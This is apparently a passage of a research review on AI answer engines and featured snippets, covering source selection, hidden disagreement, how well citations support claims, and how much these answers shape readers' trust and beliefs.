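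*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audits Reddit Answers. Reddit is a discussion site made up of thousands of communities, and its answer engine, Reddit Answers, writes answers from users' posts and comments. The researchers took 500 posts from each of 20 communities where people ask for advice on matters such as health, money, law and relationships. They condensed each post into a short question and ran all 10,000 questions three times. Then they collected the full discussions behind the 30,000 answers, which contained 14.68 million comments, and compared the comments the system used with those it did not use.

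The system mostly used comments that were already popular. When the comments in a discussion were ranked by score from 0 to 1, the median selected comment stood at 0.91 and the median unselected one at 0.45. Selected comments typically appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, and the rest 5.9 hours after. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. Comments that Reddit marks as controversial, meaning that users' votes were split, were about a sixth as likely to be selected as other comments. Much of that gap came from their lower visibility, but some remained when the researchers compared comments of similar score and position.

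This could be reasonable, since a downvoted comment about tenancy law may be wrong. Goyal and colleagues didn't assess whether comments were correct. People who read the discussion also tend to start with the popular comments. But early votes attract more votes, so a high score partly reflects how early a comment was posted. Scrolling through the discussion also shows readers that other people replied and were voted down, which they can't learn from the answer alone.

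Selection also depended on style. Formal comments and those that told people what to do were more likely to be selected, while comments about personal experience were less likely. The rewriting then removed most of the personal experience that was left. In a subset of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers written from them. When GPT-5 answered the same questions from a web search, these words made up 0.9% of its answers.

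First-person wording helps readers see what kind of evidence they have. If one person writes that a drug ruined their sleep and another that they have never slept better, both can be right, and a new patient who reads both can see that the effect varies. A summary such as "This medication may affect sleep" is also true, but it leaves out that the effect goes in opposite directions and how many people reported it. Reddit Answers quotes some comments directly and links to them, so readers can recover part of what is lost in rewriting.

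Reddit Answers didn't sound more certain than its sources, however. Hedging words rose slightly, from 4.0% of the comments to 4.7% of the answers, and words expressing certainty became less common. By contrast, *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) argues that search makes generated answers less tentative. On 11,000 queries, words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the answers that an OpenAI model wrote from memory, 1.5% when the same model searched the web, and 1.0% of AI Overviews.

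Those large drops of 40% and 60% may not mean that the answers concealed doubt. Most of the queries were requests for information that one good page can settle, and there is less reason to write "perhaps" when a model has just retrieved the date of a battle than when it relies on its training. The 60% figure also compares models from two different companies. The relevant comparison is between an answer's hedging and that of the pages it cites. Huang and colleagues didn't make that comparison, but the Reddit audit did and found a small rise in hedging.

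Their evidence on how much each source contributes to an answer is more telling. They broke answers into single statements and estimated how far each cited page supported those statements. AI Overviews drew 22 percentage points less on forums and social media than on the other pages they cited, and 14 points less on pages with a negative tone. An Overview may therefore cite a forum full of complaints but include very little of what the complainers wrote, while the link makes it look as if their views were included.

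Whether that is the wrong weight depends on the complaints, which the method can't assess. The method also favours long pages, because it scores each page by its best-matching passage and a long page has more passages to match. When the researchers averaged over passages instead, AI Overviews' apparent bias against short pages almost vanished. They don't report the same check for forums or negative pages, so the size of those gaps is uncertain.

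### Flat answers to open questions

The most direct measurement of hidden disagreement comes from Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. They took yes-or-no questions that people had put to ChatGPT, ran them through five answer engines and Google's results list, and labelled each generated answer as yes, no or mixed. They labelled the top ten results the same way, using only the title, address and extract, roughly what someone skimming the page would see.

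All ten results agreed for only 16% of the questions. Of the generated answers, 55% were yes, 19% were no and 26% were mixed. If these figures cover the same questions, at least 58% of the generated answers gave an unqualified yes or no when the listed results did not all agree.

Some of those flat answers were surely appropriate. One question, for example, was whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, which is a matter of settled fact. A list would also have counted as divided if it had one vague extract among ten clear ones. The 58% is therefore a rough upper limit on hidden disagreement that matters. It includes cases where the apparent disagreement came from outdated or careless pages, or from extracts that cut off the important words.

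More worryingly, one AI Overview correctly answered no to the Soria question, and five minutes later another answered yes. Across the five engines, between 9% and 27% of verdicts changed within five minutes, even with the models' randomness set to its minimum where the engine allowed it. The engines had no stable answer to these questions, but each reader saw one confident verdict and had no reason to ask again.

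The engines did better at covering a range of topics. Kirsten and colleagues also listed the concepts that came up for each query and found that generated answers covered 71% to 78% of them, close to the 78% covered by the ten results. The gap was wider on the queries where the engines agreed least, which tended to be vague or ambiguous. On those, the list covered 67% and AI Overviews 55%. Generated answers therefore seem to mention most of the topics that a list does, and differ from it more in giving a verdict.

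Verdicts were common even on questions about policy and values. Grossman and colleagues ran 1,000 debate questions and found that 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The questions included whether armies should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. Some of these answers went on to present the other side, but a reader who stops after the first line sees only the verdict.

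Answers tend to be more one-sided when the question is one-sided. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 people, mostly researchers and doctoral students, use the answer engines YouChat, Bing Copilot and Perplexity alongside Google. Some questions leaned one way, such as "Why should zoos exist?" Nineteen of the 21 complained that viewpoints were missing. One noticed that the cited pages discussed both good and bad points, while the answer seemed to be "trying to just conform to my question". In that case, the engine had retrieved pages that covered the disagreement but left it out when combining them into an answer.

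More searching doesn't reliably stop an answer from hiding disagreement. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested deep research tools, which run many searches and then write a long report. It counted a report as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. That is an easy test to pass, yet 54.7% of GPT-5's reports failed it, as did 63.1% of YouChat's and 94.8% of Copilot's.

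Admittedly, someone who asks why zoos should exist has asked for reasons in favour, and knows the question is one-sided. A list of search results for the same words would probably also consist mainly of pages in favour. But people often phrase questions this way because they already hold the view, and they are the ones who would learn most from the other side. Unlike a page titled "Ten reasons to love zoos", a long report with dozens of citations also looks like a survey of the whole subject.

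### Models that have both sides in front of them

These audits often don't show whether the engine failed to find the other side or found it and left it out. Researchers can tell these cases apart by giving a model pages they know conflict.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B, on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The researchers gave each model pages from both sides and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject. They then split each report into single claims and checked every claim against every page. For between 51% and 54% of the claims, at least one page supported the claim and at least one other contradicted it.

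Asking for balance made little difference. Instructions to be cautious and consider all perspectives moved GPT-5.4-Mini's share from 51.3% to 50.4%. Detailed rules about attributing claims and noting conflicts brought it to 50.2% and made Qwen3's score worse.

The scoring method may explain part of this failure. Suppose a report states that one designer finds infinite scrolling engaging and another finds it exhausting. That describes the dispute fairly, but the scoring method splits it into two claims, and a page on the other side may contradict each one. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed rules didn't help, and they call the results suggestive. The contradicted claims also weren't evenly disputed on the whole. Averaged over all claims, only about 15% of the pages that took a position on a claim contradicted it.

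Pointing out specific conflicts worked better than asking for balance in general. In a second experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions using ten web pages. The researchers had each model check its answer against the pages, showed it the conflicts it had found, and let it answer again. Accuracy rose for all four models, with the largest gain for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 84.9% to 89.0%. On questions where that model had found a conflict, it corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed about 3% of its right ones to wrong ones.

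One of the spoiled answers shows how false balance, or worse, can result. A model had correctly answered that chewing gum is not illegal in Singapore, but importing and selling it are. When it rechecked the conflict, it found that more of the pages described chewing gum as illegal, and it changed its answer. It had detected the disagreement but had no good way to tell which pages were reliable.

Experiments by Cattan and colleagues suggest a remedy. The models they tested could generally write accurate answers that stayed close to the pages, but often handled the conflict wrongly, for example by presenting only one side of a real debate. The answers improved substantially when the researchers prompted the models to identify the kind of conflict first. Detecting a conflict is of limited use unless the system also identifies whether it comes from a dispute, an old page or a mistake.

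### When an answer shows a dispute better than a list

Defenders of answer engines can point out that a list of sources doesn't state a disagreement either. Readers have to notice that the pages conflict, work out what they disagree about, and guess how many people hold each view. Most readers open only one page, which may well be one-sided. An answer engine can describe the disagreement in one sentence, such as "Most guidelines advise against standing desks for back pain, but two small trials found short-term relief."

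Lists can also suggest disputes that don't exist. Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got extracts with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates referred to different events in the company's history. A system that reads whole articles can explain this, while someone who skims the extracts sees only three dates that seem to conflict. AI Overviews work from snippets, so they may lack some of this advantage.

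Some evidence suggests that people benefit when a system argues both sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people in the United States judged whether contested claims about COVID-19 were true. Some followed a debate between AI systems, and others consulted a single AI adviser. Those who followed the debate were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better, even when they had started with strong opinions. This suggests that a single AI adviser is a poor way to present a controversial question. It doesn't show that an answer describing the dispute works better than a list of links, because these claims had right answers and nobody in the experiment used a results list.

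The reply is right about what answers can do, but how often they do it depends on the question and the product. Engines are more likely to report a dispute when the question doesn't already take a side, and when the system makes the model look for conflicts and identify their cause. Google's AI Overviews opened with a verdict on debate questions six times as often as its Gemini did, which suggests that Google could make Overviews take sides much less often.

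Checking for conflicts takes time. When Liu and colleagues used a small, fast model to compare claims with their sources, each item took almost ten seconds, and a full answer contains many claims. That is too slow for a results page, which people expect to load almost instantly. Liu and colleagues suggest checking only an answer's most important claims, which would be enough to catch an unqualified "yes" at the top.

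## Featured snippets, the earlier single answer

Google introduced featured snippets in January 2014, ten years before AI Overviews, so researchers have had time to study how much one prominent answer influences people and how often it is wrong.

Findings from snippets about how much a prominent answer influences readers probably apply to Overviews too. The findings about accuracy may not, because copying from one page and rewriting several cause different errors. A snippet can't contain a claim that is missing from its source page, but it can leave out the sentence that follows the copied text.

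### Early failures and what Google changed

In June 2015, a Google search for "Who will be the next president?" produced a snippet reading "Hillary Clinton is the next President of the United States". *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the text, which seems to come from an article giving ten reasons to expect her to win. One writer's prediction looked like a fact because Google placed it above the results as an answer.

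Two later failures drew more attention in 2017, when critics found snippets reading "women are evil" and others claiming that Barack Obama was planning a coup. Google admitted in January 2018 that it had failed because it gave too little weight to the authority of pages when queries were rare or fringe. It had since given its paid search raters more detailed examples of bad pages, including hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories. It might also show no snippet when its systems detected that a query was likely to bring up such pages.

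Google also described errors that more reputable sources would not have prevented. It showed a passage about sundials for the query "How did the Romans tell time at night". The source page explained that the Romans used water clocks at night, but Google picked a passage that answered the more common question of how they told time. People who searched "are reptiles good pets" got a snippet that contradicted the one for "are reptiles bad pets", because the system favoured pages that matched the wording of the query. Google said it was exploring solutions, including showing more than one response.

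Within weeks Google began to show more than one snippet for some queries, but the aim was to cover different meanings of the same query. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Multifaceted Featured Snippets Focuses On Multi-Intent Queries* (2018) gives Google's example, "garden needs full sun?", which could mean either "what garden plants need full sun?" or "what counts as full sun?" Search Engine Land's *Multifaceted featured snippets begin rolling out in Google search results* explains that the format is meant for cases where the user may have meant a different question. That helps with ambiguity, but reptile lovers and reptile sceptics ask the same question and disagree about the answer. Google planned to extend the format to other kinds of query, but its help page on snippets still describes one box as the usual case.

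### How often snippets misled

In its 2018 post, Google cited a test by an outside company, Stone Temple, which had found that 97.4% of snippets and similar direct answers were accurate. Researchers who audited answers on narrower subjects found much lower accuracy.

In *Searching for Representation*, Lurie and Mulligan (2021) studied searches that Californians might have used in May 2020 to find out who represented them in Congress. Roughly a tenth of the top results were likely to mislead the searcher, and 70% of the misleading results were featured snippets. Some of these snippets came from accurate Wikipedia pages and became misleading only when Google extracted a passage. A passage naming one member of Congress, for instance, can be true and still mislead a reader whose county is split between several districts, a split the full page would have shown.

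*The accuracy and completeness of drug information in Google snippet blocks* (Nguyen, 2021) compared 46 snippets about ten common prescription drugs, collected in December 2019, with the official patient guides that the US regulator requires. Two pharmacists scored each snippet from 1 (less than 25% of the information accurate or complete) to 5 (all of it). The averages were 2.40 for accuracy and 1.87 for completeness. Every snippet on how to take a drug scored 1 on both. Seventeen of the 46 snippets came from the commercial site RxList and only two from the regulator's site.

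Nguyen defined accuracy as the amount of factual information, so these scores don't mean that most of the statements were false. Nguyen attributed the low marks partly to snippets being too general, and a passage of a few lines could hardly contain as much as a patient guide. But relying on a snippet that left out half the instructions could still harm a patient starting a new drug, even if a test like Stone Temple's would count the snippet as accurate.

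### How far one answer moves people

Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, tested what happens when the snippet is wrong. They asked 96 people in the United Kingdom four medical questions that most people can't answer, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag and whether traction helps with low back pain. The correct answers came from systematic reviews of the clinical evidence. For each question, participants gave an answer, looked at a page of ten results, rated the credibility of each result, and answered again. Each participant saw four kinds of page, one per question.

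| Top of the page | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary result | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| A correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| A wrong snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| A snippet contradicting the participant's first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

Of the 96 people, 60 had the right answer before they saw a wrong snippet and 31 had it afterwards, even though nine other results appeared below the snippet. The paper's significance tests overstate the evidence because they appear to count each participant's answer ten times, once for each result they rated. If each person is counted once, the drop after a wrong snippet is still far too large to be due to chance. The gain from a correct snippet is less certain, and the small decline with the ordinary list could easily be noise.

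Wrong snippets had the largest effect on people who had been unsure of their first answer. Among them, 80.4% gave the wrong answer after seeing a wrong snippet, compared with 34.0% after seeing the plain list. For people who had been confident, the figures were 43.8% and 38.7%. Participants' average confidence on a seven-point scale rose to 4.89 after a wrong snippet, the same as after a correct one.

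Participants also rated snippets as more credible than an ordinary result in first place, by 7.8 to 6.49 on an 11-point scale. Wrong snippets scored higher than correct ones. Each question had only one wrong and one correct passage, so the difference may reflect the wording of a few passages more than a general preference for errors. The snippets did not clearly change how accurately people judged the other results on the page.

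These figures also give a rough idea of how reliable a snippet has to be to match a list of links. If 78% of snippets were correct and the rest wrong, the average final score would be about 65.6%, the same as with the list alone. But the groups started from different levels, and comparing the changes in their scores puts the break-even point at 58%. On questions like these, a snippet that is right nine times in ten would leave people better informed on average than a page of links, but would seriously mislead them the tenth time. The comparison favors snippets in one respect, because participants could not open any of the pages and read further, as they could with a real list.

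In a second experiment, participants could click on results, and the questions had no correct answer. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, recruited 182 people who had no strong view on one of three topics, which were whether obesity is a disease, whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and whether intellectual property rights should exist. Each person saw a snippet for or against, followed by nine results that kept the page balanced between the two sides. For a given topic, the same four documents always filled the top four places, and the experimenters varied which one appeared first, in the snippet box.

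On a seven-point attitude scale, people who saw a snippet in favour moved an average of 0.55 points towards agreement, and people who saw one against moved 0.28 points towards disagreement. The gap between the groups was about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for such a small change to the page. Only 17.6% of participants opened any result, and just over half of the clicks went to the snippet's own source. Because every page had a snippet, the experiment can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of being first.

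Some participants adopted the snippet's reasons as well as its side. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven kinds, such as moral, economic and practical. Of the 99 people who gave usable explanations and hadn't used the snippet's kind of argument before seeing it, 32 used it afterwards. They compared this with the one in seven expected by chance if all seven kinds were equally likely. That is a weak benchmark, because some arguments come to mind much more readily than others on any topic.

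Many of these people had clearly thought about what they read. One participant said they had never thought about patents on medicines before, and another doubted that the snippet came from a reputable source. Changing your mind because of a new argument is a good way to learn, but the search engine's choice of passage determined which argument people took up, when an equally good one for the other side stood just below. When Bink and colleagues looked up the three topics on Google itself, they got one-sided snippets for all of them, including one on school uniforms from a Britannica article that set out both sides.

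Epstein and colleagues report the largest effects. They asked American voters to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010. In two experiments with a simulated search engine, answer boxes shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6%, and could also reduce the number of results people clicked and the time they spent searching. In a third experiment, a single spoken answer from a simulated Alexa voice assistant, with no list of results, shifted preferences by more than 40%. These effects are probably close to the upper limit, because the boxes were far blunter than ordinary snippets, opening with lines such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", and the participants had no stake in the election and mostly barely knew the candidates.

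A wrong answer at the top of the results still seems to mislead people when it is generated rather than copied from a page. When Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, put a deliberately wrong AI Overview above the results for three of the same medical questions, 43.2% of people answered correctly, compared with 65.9% of those who had only the links. But in all of these experiments the researchers chose the error or the slant, so they measured how much damage a bad answer does, not how often a model produces one when it combines several pages. They also didn't test an answer whose sentences are all true but which merges two opposing views into one, a fault that a copied passage can't have.

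### Snippets and Overviews on the same page

For a while, Google often showed a featured snippet and an AI Overview together, so the two could be compared directly. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025, all based on real searches. An Overview appeared for 84% of the questions, a snippet for 32.5%, and both for 322 of them.

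The two answers were inconsistent in 32.3% of those pairs. Only 1.8% of the pairs, about six, were outright contradictions. One of these concerned whether feta cheese, which can carry listeria, bacteria that can cause miscarriage, is safe in pregnancy. In another 18.7% of pairs, the answers gave different numbers, such as how long something lasts or when it should happen. The remaining 11.8% differed in other ways, such as the age at which advice applied, how serious a risk was, or whether the answer addressed the question at all. When the coders compared only the parts that Google had highlighted, which may be all a hurried parent reads, the inconsistent share rose to 40.7%.

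Hu and colleagues compared the Overviews with the snippets but didn't check either against medical guidelines, so the audit can't show which was wrong more often. Where two figures don't overlap, at least one must be wrong or apply to a different case. A reader who sees both boxes at least has a warning that something is wrong. Another 950 pages had an Overview but no snippet that could contradict it, and there is no reason to think those Overviews were more reliable.

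Only about 11% of Overviews and 7% of snippets advised the reader to consult a health professional. Many of the questions hardly needed such advice, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no standard exists for when it should appear. On questions about whether particular things were safe or unsafe, Overviews firmly recommended seeing a professional in 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the wording, and snippets did so in 4% to 10%. These rates still look low for questions about what is safe for a baby.

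Snippets and Overviews both relied less on low-credibility sites than the results list did. Hu and colleagues graded the 144 most frequently linked sites by hand. Low-credibility sites, mainly shops and social media, accounted for 35% of the links in the results list, 17% of those in Overviews and 9% of those behind snippets. Sites of low or middling credibility still made up nearly half of the sources for both kinds of answer, with health magazines and Wikipedia in the middle group. Across the full set of sites, though, snippets drew on businesses and shops more often than the list did. This matters more for a snippet than for an Overview, because a snippet usually has no second source to correct a seller's claims.

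Rewriting had some advantages. The coders judged 96.6% of Overviews highly relevant to the question, compared with 88.7% of snippets. This is to be expected, since a model can write an answer to the question, while a snippet has to reuse a passage written for another purpose. Overviews also seemed to avoid the reptile problem. Hu and colleagues examined 118 questions that each produced an Overview in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as whether infants can have juice, whether it is safe and whether it is unsafe. They found no statistically significant link between the slant of the question and that of the answer. However, the result was close enough to the threshold that they could have missed a modest effect, and sources mostly agree on medical safety. The finding therefore doesn't contradict other audits that found one-sided answers on topics such as zoos.

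The pages' code also contained 157 Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of visible Overviews. Where a snippet was also present, only 31% of the hidden Overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden ones contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. So in 2025 Google was apparently still using the remedy it had adopted for snippets seven years earlier, showing no answer when it expected a bad one.

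## Trust, citations and checking

People trust an answer when they believe it, or act on it, without looking into it further. Their trust is warranted if they have good enough grounds for thinking the answer is right. A reader can trust an invented answer because it looks well sourced, or distrust a sound one because it is labeled as AI-generated. If people in an experiment trust answers more, that could therefore be a benefit or a harm, depending on whether trust rose more for true answers than for false ones.

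Links make it possible to check an answer, but an answer that someone could check may still be one that nobody has checked.

### Why an unopened link reassures

A citation can be a good reason to believe a claim more, even if you never look at the source. A historian who invents a footnote risks her reputation, because any reader might look it up. Few readers do, but the chance that one will gives her a reason to cite honestly, which protects the readers who don't check.

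This reasoning works poorly for answer engines. A citation is evidence for a claim only if well-supported claims are more likely than unsupported ones to have a citation. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews in March and April 2026, and every one had at least one link. In the pages they checked, they found no support for any of the claims in 64 of these Overviews. Readers therefore could not tell from the presence of links whether the pages supported an Overview.

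Readers also can't rely much on one another's checking. Thousands of people read the same encyclopaedia article, so one person's correction helps the others. Overviews change so often that a reader who finds a mistake in one may help only themselves. When Xu and colleagues ran the same query on different days and got an Overview both times, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages in 0.24%. These were trending queries, whose answers should change with the news, so answers on topics like back pain may be more stable.

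In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) suggest that citations increase trust because people take others' endorsement as a sign that something is good, and a citation looks like an endorsement. They also use the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic to work unwatched. If so, a link that makes readers trust an answer also makes them less inclined to open it.

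Checking also takes time. The average Overview in Xu and colleagues' collection cited eight pages and made 13 claims. Checking every claim would mean reading more pages than almost anyone opens from a results list, and would use up the time the answer had saved. A sensible reader would check only the claim a decision depends on.

### How often the cited pages support the answer

Claim support is whether a cited page backs up the statement it is cited for. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit, used human evaluators to check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. A study of answer engines by Venkit and colleagues, first released in 2024, found similar faults, including facts attributed to the wrong source.

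Xu and colleagues ran the largest check of AI Overviews against their cited sources. They used a language model to split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its Overview cited. A claim passed if the pages supported it, even in vaguer terms. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two cases, the model had rated the claim as better supported than it was.

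The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, for three reasons (the shares below are rounded).

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS (the pages named only other sellers) |
| A statement that contradicted it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages described a single loop around it) |
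| Statements that contradicted each other | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) |

Xu and colleagues call the first kind of failure "omission", meaning that the answer makes a claim the sources omit. Their method can't detect the opposite fault, in which an answer hides disagreement by leaving out something the sources contain. For example, an Overview that accurately reported two favourable trials of standing desks and ignored an unfavourable one would get a perfect score.

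The rise in citation support from 51.5% in 2023 to 89% in 2026 exaggerates the improvement. Liu, Zhang and Liang scored whole sentences against the citations attached to them, while Xu and colleagues scored single claims against all the cited pages. If each claim has an 89% chance of support, a sentence that makes two independent claims has only a 79% chance of full support. But the rise is large enough that answer engines have probably still improved.

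The 11% may also be too high. Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Fewer than half of the climate claims passed, mostly because they were weather forecasts and the weather sites had updated their figures before the researchers read them. Health claims did best, at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7%.

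Good sources did not ensure faithful claims. Xu and colleagues describe source quality and claim support as "largely independent", which is plausible because Google's systems select the page but the model writes the sentence, and it can add a detail from its training or swap two figures even when the page is reputable. The paper gives no statistic for this independence, though, and its results by topic suggest some connection. Overviews on health, politics, science and business cited more credible sites than those on shopping, technology and jobs, and their claims were also better supported. Leaving out fast-changing pages narrows that gap but doesn't close it. Better sources would probably reduce unsupported claims a little, but not eliminate them.

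### An answer of ten claims

Suppose each claim in an answer has an 11% chance of not being supported by the cited pages, and the errors are independent. About 69% of answers with ten claims would then contain at least one unsupported claim, because the chance that all ten are supported is 0.89^10, or about 31%. With the lower figure of 5.3%, the share would still be 42%.

Errors in one answer are probably not independent, because they often have a common cause. If the model misreads a page, it may get several claims wrong, and if it relies on an old weather forecast, every temperature may fail the check. The results fit this explanation. If errors were independent, an Overview with 13 claims, the average number, would have a 78% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, but only 58% of the Overviews had one. Differences in length explain part of the gap, but they are less likely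 to explain why 2.7% of Overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims. With independent errors, that would happen in about 2 of every 10,000 answers with 13 claims.

The unsupported claims were clustered. About 42% of Overviews had none, and the rest averaged 2.5 each. Readers who check and find one unsupported claim therefore have reason to doubt the other claims in the same answer, but readers who check nothing can't tell which kind of answer they have.

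The 11% is the share of claims for which a reader who opened the links would not have found clear support. It is not an error rate, because an unsupported claim may still be true. AXS may well have sold Coachella tickets, and many of the weather forecasts were probably correct when Google showed them. Claims with support can also be false, as in the AI Overview about the Jake Paul fight, which had a source for its false result.

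### Whether the cited sites are good ones

An accurate summary of a bad page is still bad information, and three audits seem to disagree about how good the cited pages are.

| Audit | Searches | Measure of quality | Result for AI answers, compared with the results list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries in the US, 2026 | Credibility ratings of news sites | More credible sites |
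| Grossman and colleagues | Mostly everyday queries, 2025 | Popularity and type of site | Fewer popular, government and educational sites |
| Aral and colleagues | Real users' queries, run in 243 countries, 2024 and 2025 | Credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check | More low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones |

The first two results are compatible because the teams counted different things. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of results. But Grossman and colleagues counted fewer than nine links per first page, while Xu and colleagues counted about 32, presumably because they included videos and social media posts. Half of their first-page links went to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14% of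 the links in Overviews.

Few readers use all 32 links. When Xu and colleagues compared Overviews with the top three links, the links scored slightly higher, at 0.753 to 0.736. The first link alone also scored higher, at 0.777 to 0.740. Overviews drew on better sites than the page as a whole, but on slightly worse ones than a reader would reach by opening the first result.

Grossman and colleagues found that the top-ranked source came from one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries on the results list, 40.0% in Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini's answers. Popularity is a poor measure of credibility, since popular sites include both national newspapers and Facebook. The researchers had credibility ratings only for queries about politicians, and only for about half of the sources. For those queries, the share of sources with questionable ratings was 10.6% for the list, 11.4%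 for Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. It may matter more that both answer engines cited government sites such as congress.gov less often. Overviews partly replaced them with news sites such as Politico and AP News, while Gemini relied more on Fandom, a collection of fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopaedia.

The third audit, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), is harder to reconcile with the first. It found that AI answers cited less credible sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Xu and colleagues repeated their own comparison with ratings from the same organisation and still found that Overviews cited more credible sites, so the choice of ratings can't fully explain the disagreement. Google may have changed how it picks sources between 2025 and 2026, or it may pick them differently for trending queries. *The Rise of AI Search* also found that AI answers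 favoured the 1,000 most popular sites, the reverse of what Grossman and colleagues found. It is too early to say whether answer engines generally use better or worse sources than lists.

Ratings of whole sites also miss some problems with individual pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-written text. The program classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, as Allaham and Diakopoulos note, but they may contain mistakes that no person has reviewed. A reader who follows the link may also find no human author behind the claim.

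### What raises and lowers trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest experiment on this, with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read answers, taken from real AI Overviews, to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone saw the same information for a given question, but the researchers presented it as either AI search or traditional search, and varied what they added to the AI version. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the information was.

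Adding reference links raised trust by about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. It was clear for only three of the nine questions, and not for those on vaccines or climate change. The text itself stayed the same, so the experiment shows that bad links are as persuasive as good ones, but it doesn't directly show that they make people believe false statements.

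Coloured highlighting that showed how certain the model was lowered trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. Google's explanation of how AI Overviews work did not change trust on average. The AI label also seemed to lower trust slightly compared with the same text presented as traditional search, but only this result weakened when Li and Aral tested it a second way.

Ding and colleagues got a somewhat different result for bad links. In their study, 303 people each asked ten questions and saw short ChatGPT answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were random, taken from earlier participants' unrelated questions. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. Li and Aral's invalid links may have looked plausible, whereas a web address about car repairs is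 obviously out of place under an answer about the Moon.

Most of Ding and colleagues' participants never saw the addresses, because the citations appeared as numbers until someone moved the mouse over them. People did this for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, although 42% of participants did it at least once. Those who looked gave lower trust ratings. That fits Baier's idea that distrust leads to monitoring, but people may instead have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant address.

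Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot, and their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students can't tell us much about the public, but people who haven't been asked to judge accuracy probably check references even less often.

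People pay more attention to sources that are more visible, but they don't necessarily read them more. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people use a chatbot to research and write a short essay on a controversial topic. One group saw no sources, and the others saw one of four layouts. Participants hovered over sources about 25 times each when the details were always visible, in a sidebar or below the answer, and about four or five times when they had to open a list or point at a citation. Some of the extra hovering is surely the mouse passing over a larger area of the screen. Clicks averaged less than one per person in every layout.

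The sidebar was also the only layout that increased participants' agreement with the claims about their topic. If that effect is real, showing sources next to the text can make an answer more persuasive even when people don't read the sources. But He and Liu tested four layouts on nine outcomes, so one or two effects of this strength could have appeared by chance.

More people now see AI summaries and could be persuaded by them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) describes an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of US adults said they came across AI summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Another 18% said they sometimes did. These figures are self-reported, and Eddy notes that the rise may partly reflect people noticing the summaries more. Familiarity may also affect trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, frequent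 users of AI search trusted the same text more than infrequent users did, but perhaps they used AI search often because they already trusted it.

### Whether readers notice a bad answer

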